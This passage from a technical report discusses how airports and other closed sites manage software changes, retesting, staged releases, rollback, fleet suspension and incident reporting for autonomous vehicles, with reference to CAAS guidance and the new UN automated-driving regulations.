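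Europe has a comparable rule for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires an operating manual with a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. It does not specify which tests should follow a change, but a site could use a list from the regulation's approval tests for a new route. The list gives eight positions for the smallest object the car must detect, such as behind a curve and at the top or bottom of a ramp.

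Singapore's retesting conditions also appear only in the appendix on trials, and under Framework 2 they apply to phases 2 to 4. An airport should repeat them in its approval for regular service, so nobody can argue that they ended with the trial.

### Are acceleration and braking settings minor?

CAAS exempts adjustments to software parameters from the closed-area retest, and gives acceleration, deceleration, turning radius and signalling duration as examples. Acceleration and deceleration directly affect how the vehicle stops. The next table uses the baggage tractor from earlier, with a speed of 15 km/h, a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s² unless a row gives a different value.

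| Adjustment | What it affects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking reduced from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s² | Stopping distance | 6.4 m | 7.9 m |
| Braking increased from 2.0 to 3.0 m/s² | Gap that a van behind needs | 4.8 m | 6.3 m |
| Acceleration increased from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s² | Stopping distance 5 m after setting off | 2.4 m | 4.1 m |

A developer might make the first adjustment to stop the carts from swaying. If a worker steps out 7 m ahead, the tractor stops about 60 cm short of the worker with the old setting but hits the worker at 1.6 m/s with the new one.

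Harder braking helps the worker but endangers the vehicle behind. The figures for the van assume that it is also travelling at 15 km/h, that its driver takes 1.5 s to react and that it brakes at 3 m/s². Stronger acceleration endangers anyone who walks out just past the stop line, because the tractor is already going 40% faster there than it used to.

The other two examples are no safer. With a smaller turning radius, the last cart in a string may cut the corner where somebody is standing. CAAS's own driving requirements call for at least three seconds of signalling before a lane change, so a developer who shortens the signal to two seconds breaks that requirement without triggering a retest.

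A good argument for some kind of exemption is that developers would leave a jerky tractor as it is if every adjustment required 1,000 km of driving. The exemption is also reasonable for settings that affect only gentle braking at junctions, provided that emergency braking has its own fixed limit. CAAS does not distinguish these settings from others.

A better rule would tie the retest to the behaviour that changes. After a braking adjustment, testers could spend an afternoon making ten full stops with and without carts, on dry and wet ground, and comparing the results with the stopping distance in the safety case. Alternatively, the developer could test both ends of a permitted deceleration range during commissioning, for example 2.0 and 2.5 m/s². Engineers could then choose any value between them without further tests, and the software would reject anything outside the range.

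### Releasing new software to a working fleet

A regression test repeats an earlier test to check that a change has not broken something the vehicle could already do. The need for regression tests grows with the number of changes. If each fix has a 2% chance of breaking something else, ten fixes have an 18% chance of breaking at least one thing (1 − 0.98^10). The full repeat at the end of CAAS's closed-area phase is a regression test.

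The set of tests should grow too. Each incident and each necessary intervention can become a new test, built from the recorded sensor data. The old software should fail this test and the new software should pass it. If the old software passes, the test has not reproduced the problem. Developers may tune the software to tests they know, so the site should withhold a few from them.

Recorded data cannot show the results of the new version's decisions. If the new version would have braked earlier, the recording still shows what happened after the old version braked late. The next step is to install the new version on a working tractor without giving it control. It processes live sensor data while the old version drives, and engineers study the moments when the new version would have acted differently.

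In a staged release, the new version then takes control of a few vehicles before the rest. Suppose an update causes one incident every 2,000 km on average, and each tractor drives 40 km a day. Over two weeks, a fleet of 24 would have about seven incidents. Two tractors would cover only 1,120 km and have a 43% chance of at least one incident.

The small first stage limits the damage, but two weeks without an incident are weak evidence that the update is safe. More frequent events, such as unnecessary stops, are more informative. If tractors normally make 50 unnecessary stops per 1,000 km, two of them should make about 56 in the fortnight. An update that raises the rate by half would produce about 84, nearly four standard deviations above normal. The 22 tractors with the old software provide a comparison in the same weather and traffic, as long as they work the same routes and hours. Control-room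 staff also need to see which version each tractor has, because the versions may behave differently at the same junction.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one causes trouble. The site needs a stored copy of the old software and the map and settings used with it. Staff should install the old version only on parked vehicles, and check which version is installed before releasing them.

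Returning to old software does not always restore an approved configuration. If an update arrives with a new lidar model and engineers later remove only the update, they create an untested combination, and the old software may not read the new sensor correctly. Rollback can also reopen a security hole that the update had closed. The developer should therefore try the rollback on one tractor before releasing the update to any others. Changing hardware and software at different times also helps.

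Road regulators have started working on the same problems. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage AI, including how they control changes, partly to avoid reapproving every model update (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That could work for a manufacturer with frequent updates and a good record. A site should still run its own detection tests, because an audit of the company's process may not reveal that the latest version fails to detect a kneeling mechanic.

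### Stopping a model and starting it again

In Singapore, if the airport's preliminary findings after an accident or incident indicate that the autonomous driving function was directly responsible, all trials and operations with the same model should stop as soon as possible. This rule is stricter than the airport's infraction limits.

A suspended operation should restart only when one of three conditions holds:

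- The airport is satisfied that all the safety issues have been resolved.
- The vehicle did not contribute to the accident or incident.
- The cause is not systematic across the fleet.

Stopping the whole model makes sense for a software fault, because every tractor of that model has the same software. The rule may be too narrow, since a cargo tractor and a baggage tractor can be different models with the same driving software. Staff should check which other models use the suspected version.

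The rule also depends on how quickly the airport reaches its preliminary findings. CAAS sets no deadline for these, and the other tractors may keep working in the meantime. After a collision with a person, it is safer to stop the other tractors immediately, in parking areas where possible, and return them to service if an initial review of the data rules out the software as the cause.

The rule could be burdensome for lesser events. Because route departures count as incidents, a single wrong turn could halt the whole fleet. If 24 tractors together drive 960 km a day and have one such incident every 20,000 km, each halt would follow about 21 days of driving. With three-day halts, the fleet would be out of service an eighth of the time. The supplier would have a strong reason to argue that its software was not "directly responsible". Keeping enough crewed tractors and drivers available to prevent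 flight delays during a halt could reduce this pressure.

Under the third restart condition, if a bent lidar bracket caused a collision, technicians can inspect the other 23 tractors in a day and return them to work if their brackets are sound. The damaged tractor should stay out of service until someone has repaired and tested it, although the wording doesn't explicitly require this. A software fault will rarely meet this condition, since it may have appeared on only one tractor because only that tractor encountered the situation that triggers it.

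A repair is also a change, so if the developer fixes the fault by retraining the perception software, the closed-area tests may have to be repeated before the restart. The fleet can then return in stages, starting with two tractors and safety drivers.

### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving on roads, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Both rely more on a company's processes, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as the forum's Japanese representative explained in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, describe the main duties:

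- The manufacturer has an audited safety management system, which sets out how it handles safety from development to retirement.
- A safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".
- The manufacturer monitors vehicles in service and reports safety events.
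- Each vehicle has a data storage system for automated driving.

The rules also assume that the software does not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour. If it did, each vehicle would gradually become a different configuration, and nobody could say which one the tests had covered. Vehicles must support remote termination, which switches off automated driving and prevents anyone from reactivating it without authorisation. Operators of site fleets could use the same function to suspend a model, and it would protect recovery crews from a truck that starts moving by itself.

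The UN list of reportable events includes collisions, operation outside the ODD, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications. An unauthorised modification would include a technician shortening a detection zone without approval. CAAS gives only collisions and route departures as examples of incidents, so the UN list is a useful addition for an airport.

Under the draft that regulators circulated early in 2026, manufacturers would notify the authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report broader trends periodically, according to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. The next table compares the adopted deadlines, as Sandhu and colleagues give them, with the American and Singaporean ones. The American deadlines come from a crash-reporting order by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

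| Rules | What has to be reported | When |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Critical events | Promptly |
| UN regulations | Follow-up reports, where required | Within 30 days |
| UN regulations | Safety-performance data | Every year |
| US order | Crashes that meet specified criteria | Within five calendar days of notice |
| US order | Other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems | Every month |
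| CAAS guidance | Standard safety data, from vehicle operator to airport | Every month |

A site that copies the UN scheme should replace "promptly" with a deadline in hours. It also should not wait a year for fleet data, because 24 tractors could drive 350,000 km on several software versions in that time.

Manufacturers objected to some of the draft's thresholds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group whose members would have to file the reports, argued that "medical attention" could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also argued that a tow is a poor sign of a serious crash, because minor sensor damage can make a vehicle undrivable. That is right about severity, but for a site, a collision that breaks a forward lidar is still well worth reporting because it disables a safeguard. Consumer Reports wanted more detail, including whether remote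 staff were involved and the distance driven, which is essential for comparing software versions.

The group also found the draft unclear about how to manage changes to the ODD after certification. In October 2026, Britain suggested that the next phase of rulemaking could cover what a vehicle should do when expected remote support is missing.

### Legal status and the vehicles left out

Regulation 185 was still awaiting final adoption in early December 2026. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect on adoption, around the end of January 2027. Even then, a country can opt out by notifying the UN that it disagrees or does not intend to apply the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules would take effect in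 about a month, which does not fit this procedure.

Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It does not directly bind manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of such a regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

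Regulation 185 covers vehicle categories M, N, L6 and L7, which are road vehicles for passengers, road vehicles for goods, and light four-wheelers. Most site vehicles probably fall outside it:

| Vehicle | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage tractor built for airside use | No | It is a towing machine for a closed site |
| Mine haul truck | No | It is off-road machinery |
| Warehouse truck | No | It is an industrial truck |
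| Passenger shuttle | Perhaps | It may be a category M vehicle if it is built for roads |

The UN rules could also cover a converted road lorry that works both on roads and in a port. But type approval would not replace commissioning, because it does not include a survey of the port's junctions or radio coverage. For the other machines, a site can take ideas from the UN rules and write them into its supplier contracts.

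### Between one inspection and the next

Periodic inspection suits parts that wear slowly, such as tyres, but works poorly for software. If a vehicle is inspected once a year and updated once a month, 11 of its 12 versions each year are never inspected. A sensor fault that appears at a random time would occur, on average, six months before the next inspection.

The EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing an in-service monitoring and reporting system to fill this gap on public roads. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The project has written functional requirements with input from manufacturers and approval authorities. In April 2026 it was preparing a report on governance and on how monitoring could fit into periodic inspections.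 The project has not yet shown that the system finds faults that inspectors would miss.

Controlled sites such as airports and mines can start using telemetry to help schedule inspections sooner than road authorities, which would have to collect data from many manufacturers and private owners. These sites can require telemetry in their contracts and often have a workshop nearby. They still need inspections to find faults that no sensor measures. A tractor could also go to the workshop after a recorded impact, a software update or a month of weakening lidar returns, before its next inspection is due.
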